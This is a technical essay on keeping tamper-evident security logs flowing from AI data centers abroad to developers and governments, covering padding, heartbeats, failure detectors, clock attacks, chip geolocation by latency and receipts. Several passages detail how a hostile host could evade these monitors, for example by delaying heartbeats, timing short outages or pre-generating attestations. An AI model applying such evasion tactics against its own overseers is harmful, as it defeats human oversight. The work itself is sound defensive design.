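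Lavrentieva, Juarez and Honda (2025) report in *Rethinking the Role of Network Stacks for Website Fingerprinting Defenses* that traffic-analysis attacks have become more effective over the past decade. They argue that existing defences are inefficient partly because they run inside applications, which have limited control over the sequence of packets that leaves the machine. A recorder that pads its messages consistently may still emit an irregular stream if the operating system splits them into uneven packets or sends them at uneven intervals.

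*RFC 9347* (Hopps) specifies a packet-level tunnel. Older padding schemes put one packet into each tunnel packet, so a short message wasted most of the space. The RFC 9347 tunnel treats the traffic as a continuous flow, so a tunnel packet can hold several small packets or part of a large one, and the sender adds padding only when it runs out of data. To carry 0.8 Mbit/s in 1,400-byte packets, it would send about 71 packets a second at a constant rate.

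The strictest version keeps to this rate regardless of network conditions. Hopps forbids its use unless the user has full administrative control over every path the tunnel may take, because a sender that ignores congestion can harm other users of the network. A developer with a recorder in somebody else's data center doesn't have that control.

The alternative is a version that slows down when packets go missing and speeds up again later. One suitable algorithm halves the rate if the sender gets no feedback for four round trips. An observer can see these changes but learns nothing about the records from them, as long as the records themselves don't cause the congestion. The host can still slow the stream by dropping packets, but this slows everything in the tunnel, including traffic the host wants to leave undisturbed. A host may also have its own reasons to re-time outgoing traffic, which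 would interfere with any fixed schedule.

For the strict version, Hopps recommends a circuit breaker, a function that shuts the tunnel down and raises an alarm if heavy losses persist. This is sensible on a company's own network, but a hostile host could use it to switch off the recorder's stream by causing losses, so the developer would at least want the alarm to travel by another route.

#### The bill for a large site

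A tunnel that sends at a constant rate must be fast enough for the busiest moments, so most of what it carries at other times is padding. Suppose a site has 10,000 servers and each produces one 1 KB security record per second. The real traffic is 80 Mbit/s. If peaks are ten times higher, the tunnel must run at 800 Mbit/s around the clock, or 8.6 TB a day, about 90% of it padding. A lower rate saves money, but records then have to queue during peaks, when prompt delivery matters most. Repeating each record 100 times, as in the PillarBox example, would take 8 Gbit/s before allowing for peaks.

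Many large organizations connect their data centers with private encrypted links, but Meier, Lenders and Vanbever (2022), in *ditto*, point out that these links remain open to traffic analysis. Their system pads packets and inserts fake ones inside programmable network switches at 100 Gbit/s, so the computers at either end need no changes. Meier (2022), in *ditto prevents traffic-analysis attacks in WANs*, reports negligible overhead up to 70 Gbit/s of real traffic per link. Above that, the network slows down but the traffic is still protected. In a foreign data center, the developer would have to own the switch, because whoever runs it sees the traffic before it is padded. International network capacity would probably cost more than the switch.

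Methods with lower overhead give up some secrecy. *Classification of Encrypted IoT Traffic Despite Padding and Shaping* (2021) describes constant-rate padding as very private but very high in overhead, and discusses a compromise in which traffic flows at a constant rate only for limited periods. Some periods contain real traffic, and others, started at random, contain only fake packets. An observer sees that a period has begun but doesn't know whether it contains real traffic.

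*NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) lets the sending rate follow the actual load, within limits set by differential privacy, which mathematically bounds how much an observer can learn from the traffic. The operator chooses how much leakage to accept in exchange for lower bandwidth use and less delay. These small leaks add up, however, and a host can watch the same stream for years.

None of these methods makes it practical to send everything. A busy server can make 200,000 system calls a second. Even in Nitro's compact format, at 24 bytes per entry, 10,000 such servers would produce 384 Gbit/s before any padding. It is better to send door records, administrator logins and attestation results in a small constant-rate stream, and to keep the detailed server logs in the building or send them separately. Every 10 seconds, the recorder can add a 32-byte Merkle root of all the detailed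 logs to the small stream, so that later tampering with those logs will be detectable.

#### Hiding the alarm from someone who knows about it

Padding prevents the host from working out when an alarm has gone off. But it does little against a host that has ordered the theft, because that host already knows when its administrator will log in and can cut the link a minute beforehand.

These defences are more useful when the host doesn't know what the recorder has noticed. A technician acting alone may not realize that a cabinet has a sensor, and a state agency may not know whether its software has changed an attestation result. They would have to guess, and if they cut the link when the recorder had noticed nothing, they would draw attention to an undetected operation.

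Repetition works in both cases because the sender keeps retransmitting the record until it expires. For a developer worried mainly about the host's leadership, a larger buffer is therefore probably a better use of bandwidth than more padding.

### Second routes out of the building

All of this traffic could still leave through a single cable that the host can unplug. The developer can add a second route, which can be slow. A summary containing a sequence number, the latest hash-chain value and a signature takes up about 104 bytes. Sending one every 10 minutes uses 15 KB a day, little enough for a basic satellite messaging device. These summaries let the collector detect tail truncation while the main link is still down. If the last record received is 1042 and the next summary gives 1045 as the latest sequence number, three records exist that haven't arrived.

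The possible routes differ in who can stop them:

| Route | Whose permission it needs | Power | How the host or its government could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another local carrier | The host country's telecoms regulator | The building and the carrier's own sites | Order the carrier to block it, or cut the cable |
| Foreign satellite service | The same regulator, for the dish and the service | The building, or a battery beside the dish | Withdraw permission, jam the signal or remove the dish |
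| Link through an embassy | The host government, for any radio transmitter | The building at one end, the embassy at the other | Interrupt the stretch between the two |
| The developer's own staff | Visas and site passes | Batteries | Refuse entry, or detain or expel them |

A second carrier protects against a broken router or a mistake in one company's network. In the UAE it adds little legal independence, because the state holds a majority stake in both national carriers, e& and du. The same physical damage can also affect both carriers. In September 2025, cuts to undersea cables in the Red Sea slowed the internet for customers of both. Before paying for a second line, a developer should find out which ducts, landing stations and cables it uses, because the first line may well use the same ones.

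A satellite link avoids the cables and local exchanges, and with a battery it can survive a power cut in the building, so it offers the best protection against ordinary failures. A foreign operator is further from the host's control than Space42, the main Emirati satellite company, which was formed in the 2024 merger of Yahsat and Bayanat, a G42 subsidiary. But a foreign operator needs local permission to offer its service and would probably obey an order to withdraw it. The dish also needs a clear view of the sky from a roof that belongs to the host. Satellite signals are faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out, and the collector may not be able to tell a jammed dish from a broken one.

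An embassy has the strongest legal protection. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host state's officials may not enter it without consent, and its official correspondence is inviolable. But the treaty also requires the host state's consent for a radio transmitter, and the records must first reach the embassy from the data center. A leased cable would again depend on the local carrier, and a radio link would need a license at the data center's end. An embassy link is also more plausible for a government's collector than for a company's, since a government may not want its diplomats to run a private firm's log server.

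The developer's staff can carry far more data than any backup link. Someone who takes an encrypted drive out of the building each day can deliver all the detailed logs, though a day late. The latest hash-chain value is only 64 characters when written out, so an employee could also read it off the recorder's screen and report it by phone from somewhere else. Jamming the building would not block that call. The host could stop the employee at the gate, but that is hard to pass off as a technical fault. However, staff may have to leave during a war or a political crisis, when the other links are also most likely to fail.

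The host state has legal power over all of these routes, because it decides who may transmit from its territory and who may enter it. The routes are still partly independent, because the government would have to take a different step against each one, often through different people. They are more independent if the cheat is a company, or a few of its employees, acting without the state. Those people can unplug a cable, but they can't easily get a foreign satellite operator to suspend its service.

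The links also have to be physically independent from the recorder onward. If the satellite dish and both cables connect to one recorder with one power supply, a single switch can cut off all three. The developer can put a second recorder in another part of the site, with its own battery and its own route, and have the two exchange hash-chain values. A missile strike on the building would still destroy both recorders, so two links failing together is less suspicious when a common cause like this could explain it.

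With these measures in place, the host can hide a single record, such as the 2 a.m. login, only by cutting off every reporting route. It has to block every copy of the buffer until the record expires, stop the satellite summaries and keep the developer's staff away from the recorder. It can't restore any of these routes afterwards without exposing the gap.

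## Heartbeats, deadlines and clocks

The host can still cut off every route undetected if the collector can't distinguish a cutoff from a quiet period. If the recorder sends a heartbeat every minute, the next message is due at a set time, even when there are no security events to report.

### What to put in a heartbeat

A heartbeat that shows only that the recorder is running isn't enough, since the host could let it through and block everything else. The recorder should therefore sign a message that contains:

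- **The latest sequence number**, which reveals records that haven't arrived, as in the satellite summaries.
- **The head of the hash chain**, meaning its newest value, which keeps the host from replacing the missing records later.
- **A fresh nonce from the collector.** The collector sends a new one every minute, and the recorder returns the latest, so the host can't replay an old heartbeat.
- **The heartbeat's own number.** Suppose heartbeat 500 arrives at 12:00 and the next arrives at 12:03. If that one is number 503, the recorder kept running and the network lost two heartbeats. If it is number 501, the recorder itself stopped.
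- **The time until the next heartbeat.** Beverly and Allman (2019), in *An Internet Heartbeat*, propose that all internet devices send heartbeats, and they include the sending rate in each one. An observer who had to work out the rate from arrivals would need a long time and could easily get it wrong, especially during a failure.

With a timestamp and a signature, a heartbeat is about 160 bytes. Sending one a minute uses 230 KB a day, and sending one a second uses about 14 MB.

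These contents expose tail truncation, which counters and hash chains alone do not. Suppose the host blocks record 1043, the administrator's login, at ten seconds past 2 a.m. The next heartbeat leaves at 2:01 and gives 1043 as the latest sequence number, so the collector can detect the missing record within a minute. To prevent that, the host has to block this heartbeat and all later ones, because each gives 1043 or a higher number. It can't block only the heartbeats in which the number has risen, since all heartbeats are encrypted and the same size. The host therefore has to keep the stream silent permanently to hide one record for good, and the collector needs a threshold for how much silence triggers an alarm.

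### Why no deadline is fully reliable

Large computer systems must make a similar decision whenever one machine stops receiving messages from another, and the software that makes it is called a failure detector. The basic difficulty, as *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) explains, is that nobody can distinguish a crashed program from a very slow one if messages can take any amount of time to arrive.

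A good failure detector is complete, meaning it eventually flags every program that has crashed, and accurate, meaning it doesn't flag programs that are still running. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since flagging every program guarantees completeness and flagging none guarantees accuracy. A shorter deadline catches crashes sooner but causes more false alarms. The collector has a harder problem than an ordinary failure detector because the host can choose the delay. Whatever the deadline, the host can hold a heartbeat until one second after it and blame the network.

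The simplest detectors use a fixed deadline. An example in Hazelcast's *Failure Detector Configuration*, the documentation for a widely used distributed computing platform, has machines send a heartbeat every 5 seconds and tolerates 120 seconds of silence. Adaptive detectors set the deadline from recent experience instead. The phi-accrual detector that Hayashibara and colleagues designed replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score that rises as the silence continues:

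`φ = −log10(P_later(t))`

Here t is the time since the last heartbeat, and P_later(t) is the probability that an ordinary heartbeat would take longer than t. The detector estimates this probability from the average and spread of recent intervals, which it assumes follow a normal distribution. A score of 1 means a 10% chance that suspicion would be a mistake, 2 means 1%, and 3 means 0.1%.

Suppose heartbeats arrive every 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The score is about 2.9 after 66 seconds of silence and 6.5 after 70 seconds. The collector can set a different response for each level, such as a check of the satellite link at a low score and a call to the site at a higher one.

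The scores are less exact than they look because they assume arrival times follow a normal distribution, which doesn't allow for lost messages. A score of 8 should mean a 1 in 100 million chance of a mistake, but in a test by Hayashibara and colleagues, single lost heartbeats pushed the score that high often enough to cause most of the false alarms.

A hostile host can also make the detector slower to suspect a failure by delaying heartbeats. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* explains that a slow or unreliable network raises the average and spread of the times between heartbeats, so the detector waits longer before it suspects anything. That is sensible when nobody is causing the delays on purpose. But if the host holds some heartbeats back until the standard deviation reaches 20 seconds, the score doesn't reach 6.5 until 160 seconds after the last heartbeat. Hayashibara and colleagues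 mostly used the last 1,000 arrivals, which at one a minute cover about 17 hours, so the host could do this in less than a day. An adaptive detector therefore needs a fixed limit on how long it waits.

### Counting false alarms

With one heartbeat a minute, the collector expects 525,600 a year. If the network loses each one with probability p, independently of the others, and the alarm goes off after k misses in a row, then

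`false alarms per year = 525,600 × (1 − p) × p^k`

The factor (1 − p) counts each run of losses only once. With 1% loss, an alarm after two missed heartbeats in a row gives about 52 false alarms a year. Waiting one more minute for a third miss cuts that to about one every two years, which seems to solve the problem.

Beverly and Allman make a similar calculation for a device that sends one heartbeat per second and an observer who sees only one in 256 of them. If the device is working, the observer has a 67% chance of seeing no heartbeats for 100 seconds and a 3% chance of seeing none for 15 minutes.

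Losses on real networks aren't independent, though both calculations assume they are. Hayashibara and colleagues sent about ten heartbeats a second from Switzerland to Japan for a week in April 2004, 5.8 million in all. The network lost 0.4% of them. Independent losses at that rate would have produced about 23,000 separate interruptions, nearly all one heartbeat long. There were only 814, and the longest lasted 1,093 heartbeats, or almost two minutes.

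A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Keep the average loss at 1%, but suppose that after one lost heartbeat the next has a 50% chance of being lost too:

| Misses before the alarm | False alarms a year, independent losses | False alarms a year, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,203 | 2,628 |
| 2 | 52 | 1,314 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 657 |
| 14 | practically none | 0.3 |

The three-miss rule now gives almost two false alarms a day. To get back to fewer than one every two years, the collector has to wait for 14 misses.

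More frequent heartbeats help only with isolated losses. At one heartbeat a second, 30 independent losses in a row would practically never happen, so a 30-second silence almost certainly means a real interruption. But real interruptions are common. In the Swiss–Japanese test, the five longest lasted about 113, 85, 64, 52 and 51 seconds. A one-minute deadline would have produced three false alarms that week, and a two-minute deadline none. A week is too short to include a damaged undersea cable, and a developer would want several months of measurements from its own links before setting a deadline.

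### How long a theft takes

The deadline also depends on how much harm the host can do before it expires. One terabyte is enough for a model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes

`8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds`

or about 13 minutes. With one heartbeat a minute, a three-miss alarm goes off two to three minutes after the host cuts the link. By then at most 225 GB has left, and the developer has about ten minutes to react. With a 14-miss alarm, the thief may already have finished.

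At 100 gigabits per second, the copy takes 80 seconds, less time than even the three-miss rule needs. The developer can send heartbeats more often and shorten the deadline, but this causes more false alarms. It can also limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. With a limit of 1 gigabit per second, the same copy takes more than two hours. The limit must be enforced by equipment that the host can't reconfigure, and it won't stop someone from removing the drives.

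An alarm doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights unless someone acts on it or the developer has set the service to suspend itself automatically. The deadline also matters only for thefts that the recorder would otherwise report. If the recorder doesn't monitor outgoing traffic, a thief who already has access can copy the weights slowly while every heartbeat arrives on time.

### Short silences that add up

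With a three-miss rule, the host can cut the link just after one heartbeat and restore it just before the third missing heartbeat would be due. The collector misses only two heartbeats, so it raises no alarm, although the link was down for almost three minutes.

If the recorder keeps working during those minutes, the host only delays discovery, because the next heartbeat reveals any records that haven't arrived. If the host also switches the recorder off, no records are made, and the only thing left to discover is that the recorder stopped. The host could copy the terabyte in five such silences, so at one a night it could finish within a week without triggering the alarm.

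The collector therefore also needs a limit on total silence, such as a monthly one. That limit is hard to set if the link is poor. At one heartbeat per minute, a 30-day month has 43,200 heartbeats, and a 1% loss rate means 432 missed minutes. If the host could use all of them, it could copy 32 terabytes at 10 gigabits per second. A limit of 13 minutes a month, roughly the time needed to copy one terabyte, requires a link that loses no more than 3 heartbeats in 10,000.

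A second route makes such a limit realistic. If the collector counts a minute as silent only when no heartbeat arrives by any route, two routes that each independently lose 1% of heartbeats would produce about four silent minutes a month. A power cut or other shared failure can still silence both routes, so the parties would have to agree in advance how to count such failures.

### Proving when something happened

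A signed timestamp shows what the recorder's clock read, but not whether the clock was right. If an attestation result carries the time 2:00 and arrives at 2:10, the collector knows only that it was created no later than 2:10. It may be a day old. With a one-way stream, the collector can never establish more than this latest possible time.

Adding a nonce establishes the earliest time the measurement could have taken place. If the collector sends a nonce at 12:00:00 and receives the signed answer at 12:00:05, the measurement took place within those five seconds, because the chip can't have signed the nonce before the collector generated it. The collector needs only its own clock to know this.

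If the host delays the answer until 12:10:00, the window grows to ten minutes. The collector then knows the time of the measurement less precisely, but the host can't move the measurement outside the window.

A wide window can help the host, however. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) lists delay attacks, in which someone holds back the request until the attack is over. The host could keep the nonce for nine minutes while it removes its altered software, then pass it on and get a clean result. The collector should therefore reject even an otherwise valid answer if it takes longer than swapping the software would.

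Predictable checks are also a weakness because malware that knows the schedule can delete itself just before each measurement and return afterwards. Some of the designs that Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed prevent this by having protected hardware use a secret seed to choose when to measure.

The same method can date ordinary records. The recorder writes each nonce into the hash chain as it arrives. Suppose the collector issues a nonce at 2:00:00, the recorder stores it as entry 1043, and the administrator's login becomes entry 1044. A heartbeat that arrives at 2:01:01 contains a chain value that covers both entries. The recorder must have written the login record between 2:00:00 and 2:01:01, whatever its own clock read. During a long outage no new nonces get through, so the window for any record written then covers the whole outage, and the collector has to rely on the recorder's clock for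 a more precise time.

### Attacks on the recorder's clock

Most computers set their clocks over the network, usually with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). Here the host's network would carry both the time signal and the records. If the time messages aren't authenticated, the host can change them. Authentication prevents that, but the host can still shift the clock by delaying messages.

An NTP client notes when it sends its request (T1) and when it gets the reply (T4). The server notes when it receives the request (T2) and sends the reply (T3). The client then estimates its clock error as

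`offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2`

This formula assumes that both directions take equally long. If the host holds the reply for 10 seconds, the client sets its clock 5 seconds slow. If it holds the request instead, the clock ends up 5 seconds fast. The error from unequal delays can't exceed half the round-trip time, so a client that ignores exchanges longer than one second stays within half a second of the server.

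A larger clock shift allows a more serious attack, which Ahmadi and colleagues call pre-generated results. While the software is still unaltered, the attacker sets the clock forward and collects healthy results dated tomorrow. The next day, it alters the software and sends those results at the expected times, with signatures and timestamps that look right. A fresh nonce defeats the attack because the attacker doesn't have it in advance. SeED, one of the designs in the survey, instead relies on a hardware clock that software can read but not change.

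A recorder in a foreign data center should have a battery-powered clock that only the collector can correct. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by a second or two a day, so after a week without contact its timestamps would still be accurate enough to show whether a door opened before or after a login. A satellite-navigation receiver could get the time without using the host's network, but the host could jam or fake the signal at its own building.

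### Locating a chip by its delay

The time between a nonce and its answer also limits how far away the chip can be. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's signed answer returns after 4 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of the server that sent the nonce. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) combines such limits from several servers, called landmarks. Each limit places the chip within a disk centered on one landmark. The chip must be where all the disks overlap, so a claimed location outside that area is false.

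Shenzhen is about 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so a message from a landmark in Abu Dhabi to a chip in Shenzhen and back takes at least 40 milliseconds. Whoever controls the network can add delay, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't reduce the time below 40 milliseconds. The delay limits how far away the chip can be only if the chip signs its answer with a key that never leaves it. Otherwise a machine next to the landmark could answer for it.

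*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that an evader can also shorten delays by using private fiber and fast connections. Delays still can't fall below the limit set by the speed of light, but ordinary internet traffic takes longer than that because it takes detours and waits in queues. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the relationship between delay and distance varies as a result. A check that converts delay into distance using typical internet speeds will therefore underestimate the distance to a chip on an unusually direct line. Using only the physical limit avoids this error but gives a larger disk of possible locations.

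Avellar and Grunewald point out that someone who controls a landmark can report false times directly. A landmark in a Gulf data center would therefore need the same safeguards as the recorder.

They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A basic version already works on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and NVIDIA is developing its own. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for mandatory checks, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. To guarantee that from the speed of light alone, the answer would have to return in about half a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it, so almost every data center would need a landmark nearby.

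Congress may make location checks mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and a version that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would require security mechanisms on exported chips within a year of enactment. Rocco reported in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that the bill would be part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the final defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

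For a developer with model weights in Abu Dhabi, a quick response from the chip is strong evidence that it is still in the region. A slow response could mean that the chip has been moved, the line is congested or the host is delaying traffic. Response time doesn't show who is using the chip.

### Treating absence as tampering

Some attestation schemes for groups of small devices treat any device that is absent for too long as compromised, whatever the reason. They assume that an attacker must take a device offline for a while to open it and extract its keys. Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed 40 protocols and found three versions of this approach. Devices may send frequent heartbeats, attest frequently, or have to collect a new secret at regular intervals to stay in the group.

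*Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) describes a scheme called SCAP, in which a leader device issues a new secret each period and the devices pass it on to one another. To get the new secret, a device must prove that it has the current one. A device that misses a period can't get any later secret, so it drops out of the group permanently.

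The period must be at most half as long as the fastest physical attack. A device holds at most the current secret and the next one, so a device captured in period 8 holds the secrets for periods 8 and 9. An attack that lasts two full periods ends in period 10 at the earliest, when both secrets are useless. The scheme also needs clocks that software can't change, since a device with the wrong time could miscalculate which period it is in.

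In simulations of fixed networks, a new secret reached 500,000 devices in less than 2.3 seconds. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer also simulated devices that moved at random and often lost contact, with a period of 2.5 minutes and attacks that took at least 10 minutes. In a network whose devices could cover at most 43% of the area, the scheme averaged 65 days before wrongly excluding a healthy device. With 60 devices, which could cover 29%, the average was 2.4 days. Most errors occurred because a device wandered out of range. A longer period would have helped, but faster computation wouldn't have.

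Servers in a data center stay in place, but they restart and undergo repairs, and either can take longer than a few minutes. The rule would better suit a recorder with its own battery, because there are few harmless reasons for it to go offline. If it did, the developer's staff could inspect it before enrolling it again.

The timing assumption is weaker against a host. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer note that physical attacks typically take hours to weeks in a specialized laboratory, which leaves a wide margin over 10 minutes. But Ahmadi and colleagues also describe attacks that extract keys by measuring a device while it runs normally, and few of the protocols consider them. A host with years of access could try this without any device going absent. SCAP also needs more than half of the devices to be intact before it can identify the compromised ones. A developer can't assume this when the host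 owns nearly all of them.

The host can still make a healthy recorder look compromised by cutting its connection for long enough. Ahmadi and colleagues found that some protocols count an unresponsive device as unhealthy, while others list it separately. A collector should record missing attestations separately from failed ones, because a missing attestation, unlike a failed one, may be evidence only about the network and not about the device.

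## Stored records, receipts and late delivery

At first, the collector can't tell from missed heartbeats whether the recorder has stopped or has only lost contact. In a delivery gap, the recorder kept working and the missing records are still in the building, so the collector can fill the gap later. A recording gap can't be filled, because someone switched off, blinded or destroyed the recorder and the records never existed.

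The Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspectorate, ABACC, has had to distinguish communication trouble from equipment faults. At reactors in both countries, it shares cameras and fuel-counting detectors with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. *Four Years of Experience on State of Health (SoH) Remote Data Transmission* (Moreira, Bonino and colleagues) describes a month in which a fuel monitor kept reporting communication trouble. The software rated these reports critical, but technicians downgraded them because the monitor had kept its data and the system recovered it later. In May 2019, a fuel monitor reported a fault in its database processor that could have stopped the monitor from working properly, and technicians had to go to the plant and replace a module.

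### Keeping each record until a receipt covers it

To keep a delivery gap from becoming permanent, the recorder can use a method called store-and-forward:

1. The recorder writes each new record to disk and sends it.
2. The collector checks the record, stores it and returns a receipt, which gives the number up to which it holds every record and the hash-chain value at that point.
3. The recorder compares that chain value with its own. If they match, it may delete the records that the receipt covers.
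4. If no receipt comes, the recorder keeps the record and sends it again. The collector discards any duplicates.
5. When the link returns after an outage, the recorder first sends a heartbeat with its newest sequence number and chain value. It then sends the stored door and login records, followed by the rest of the backlog. New records go out at the same time, so they don't have to wait in the queue.

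If the collector holds records 1041, 1042 and 1045, its receipt gives 1042 as the last record before the gap, and the recorder resends 1043 and 1044. Sending the heartbeat first in step 5 commits the recorder to the contents of the whole backlog, even if the host takes it over while it is still sending the records.

The collector has to sign its receipts. Otherwise the host could fake one for record 1043, and the recorder would delete the only copy of the administrator's login. Replaying an old receipt achieves nothing, since it only covers records the collector already has. Someone who stole the collector's signing key could still forge a receipt, so the recorder should keep old records until it needs the space.

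### Storage for a 30-day outage

The space needed is the number of records per second, times their size, times the length of the outage. For one 1 KB record a second over 30 days, that is

`1 × 1,000 bytes × 2,592,000 seconds = 2.6 GB`

Signatures and chain values add about 10%. The larger streams from the earlier examples need far more:

| Stream | Rate | Storage for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Door, login and attestation records, one a second | 1 KB/s | 2.6 GB |
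| One security record a second from each of 10,000 servers | 10 MB/s | 26 TB |
| Compact system-call logs from 10,000 busy servers | 48 GB/s | 124 PB |

A cheap memory card can hold the first stream, and a few hard drives can hold the second. The third comes to about 12 TB per server, so each server would need its own large log drive.

The recorder also needs enough bandwidth to catch up afterwards:

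`time to catch up = length of outage × live rate / (link speed − live rate)`

The small stream runs at 8 kbit/s, so the recorder can clear a 30-day backlog over a 0.8 Mbit/s link in about seven hours. The second stream runs at 80 Mbit/s, so clearing the same backlog takes a little over three days at 800 Mbit/s but four months at 100 Mbit/s. A host that restores the link at reduced speed can therefore delay the records for months while claiming that the outage is over.

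When the storage fills up, every way of making room gives the host an opening:

- **Overwriting the oldest records** lets the host cut the link, carry out the theft and wait for the evidence to disappear.
- **Refusing new records** lets the host fill the storage first and then act unrecorded.
- **Thinning out the backlog** means deleting routine records and keeping the important ones. The recorder can keep a 32-byte hash of each deleted record, about a thirtieth of the original size, so that the chain still checks out. But the host may know which kinds of records count as routine.
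- **Stopping the service** until the link returns protects the evidence, but it makes a network fault much more expensive.

The host can also speed this up by flooding the recorder, as it can with PillarBox's buffer. At 100 records a second, 2.6 GB fills in about seven hours, so door and login records again need reserved space.

The simplest solution for the small stream is to buy far more storage than it needs. A 1 TB drive holds about 30 years of records at one a second, and almost four months at 100 a second. The developer can then let the recorder reject new records when the drive is full, since the collector will have detected the outage months earlier.

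The recorder should keep a second encrypted copy of the records in another part of the site, because extra capacity doesn't help if someone removes or smashes the drive. A host that controls the whole site may still find both copies.

### What late records show

Suppose the link fails at midnight, the administrator logs in at 2 a.m., and the record of that login reaches the collector at noon the next day. How much the collector can trust the record depends on what else got through during the night.

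If a satellite summary delivered the latest chain value at 2:10, the late record has to match that value, so nobody can have changed it after 2:10. If nothing got through, the late record still has to fit the chain that the collector held at midnight, but anyone with the recorder's current keys could have written a false continuation. In that case, the recorder and its keys must have stayed safe for the whole outage for an intact chain to show that nobody altered the contents afterwards.

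Forward security protects the record of a 2 a.m. login from an intruder who takes over the recorder at 5 a.m., but it doesn't protect records written after the takeover. The developer's staff may not know when the takeover happened, in which case they can't tell which records to trust. They can look for signs that someone opened the recorder's case, but a takeover through software may leave none.

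Independent evidence can help in assessing a doubtful record. For example, a recorded login might match a maintenance ticket, a badge record from the host's own system, or the servers' power draw at the time. A match makes the record more credible, though a host that controls the other sources can falsify them to match.

Even a perfectly reliable record can't stop a theft that finished before the record arrived. In the earlier example, a thief copied a terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. By noon the developer can no longer interrupt the copying, but it can close the administrator's account, investigate, claim damages and plan on the assumption that someone has the model.

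Nuclear inspectors have more time. The IAEA aims to detect within one month any diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Inspectors may still meet that target if a recording reaches them two weeks late. Nuclear monitoring methods that allow such delays may therefore be too slow for model weights.

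### Disputes over who lost a record

Receipts protect both sides. Once the collector has signed a receipt for records up to 1050, the developer can't claim that record 1043 never arrived. If the host gets a copy of each receipt, it can use them to defend itself against a developer that invents a gap to escape a contract. A record without a receipt should still be in the recorder's storage, and if it isn't, something went wrong inside the data center.

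A missing receipt proves much less. The host may have dropped the record, or delivered it and dropped the receipt. A cable outside the country may have failed. The collector may have been down, or its operator may have deliberately ignored the record.

No protocol that runs over the host's network can show whether the host or the collector was at fault. The host might discard every packet addressed to the collector, or it might forward every packet and the collector might discard them on arrival. The recorder sends the same packets and gets no reply in either case, so its log is identical. The collector's log doesn't help, because a dishonest collector operator would write that nothing arrived. The host can produce a log of the packets it forwarded, but it could have made that up too.

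More confirmations don't solve the problem. The recorder could confirm each receipt and the collector could confirm that confirmation, but the last message in any exchange goes unconfirmed and may have been lost.

A relay run by someone both sides trust, for example at an internet exchange in a third country, can help show where a record was lost. The relay signs a receipt for each encrypted packet it receives. A receipt for record 1043 shows that the host passed it on, while a missing receipt means the fault lies somewhere between the recorder and the relay. The cause could still be the host, the national carrier or the cable, so the contract has to specify who bears the consequences when nobody can prove which it was.

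### Two collectors

The recorder can also send every record to two collectors, one run by the developer and one by a government. Each should have its own route out of the building, and the recorder should delete a record only after both have signed for it. Once an hour or so, the collectors compare their highest sequence numbers, their chain values and the numbers they are missing:

| Developer has record 1043 | Government has record 1043 | Where to look for the fault |
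|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The route to the government's collector, or that collector |
| No | Yes | The route to the developer's collector, or that collector |
| No | No | The recorder, the building, or anything that both routes share |

In the first two cases, the collector that has the record can pass it to the other, which checks the signature for itself. Blocking just one route therefore helps the host only if it needs no more than the few minutes before the next comparison.

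A second collector also makes it harder for the developer to lie. A developer that has lost its most valuable model may not want to report the loss, but it can't easily hide a login that the government also knows about. If the developer won't share the contents of its logs, it can send the government only hashes and sequence numbers. The government could then confirm that record 1043 exists, and later check any copy it obtains against its hash.

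A healthy recorder never signs two different records with the same number. If the collectors hold two such records with valid signatures, someone has probably stolen the recorder's key or taken over the recorder.

ABACC and the IAEA have a partial version of this. Each agency reviews the equipment data on its own, according to Moreira and colleagues, but the data first goes to a single server at ABACC's headquarters, which passes copies to both. A fault there could leave both agencies without data. A host may also doubt that two collectors are independent if one belongs to an American company and the other to the American government.

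### Remote transmission in nuclear monitoring

Much of the IAEA's monitoring still relies on data that cameras and detectors at nuclear plants save to memory cards, which inspectors collect on their visits. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), inspectors at hundreds of sites often have to climb tall ladders and reach past barriers to get to the cards. The cards show only past events, and the laboratory argues that real-time data would allow a quicker response. It has developed a radio system that can send data through reinforced walls.

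The alternative is remote data transmission, in which the equipment sends its data to the inspectors' headquarters. Smartt's *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* reports that use of remote transmission has grown rapidly because it saves inspection effort and money. The obstacles include unreliable power and communications, and some states' reluctance to allow it. In Brazil and Argentina, for example, the equipment could have sent images from the start, but the parties at first allowed it to send only data on whether it was working. It sends that data twice a day, and the images stay on memory cards at the plants.

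The UAE has been more willing. The IAEA reported in August 2025 that the country had approved routine remote data transmission at its light-water reactors. The Emirati government therefore already lets a foreign inspectorate receive monitoring data from some of its most sensitive buildings, which is a useful precedent for a developer negotiating over a data center.

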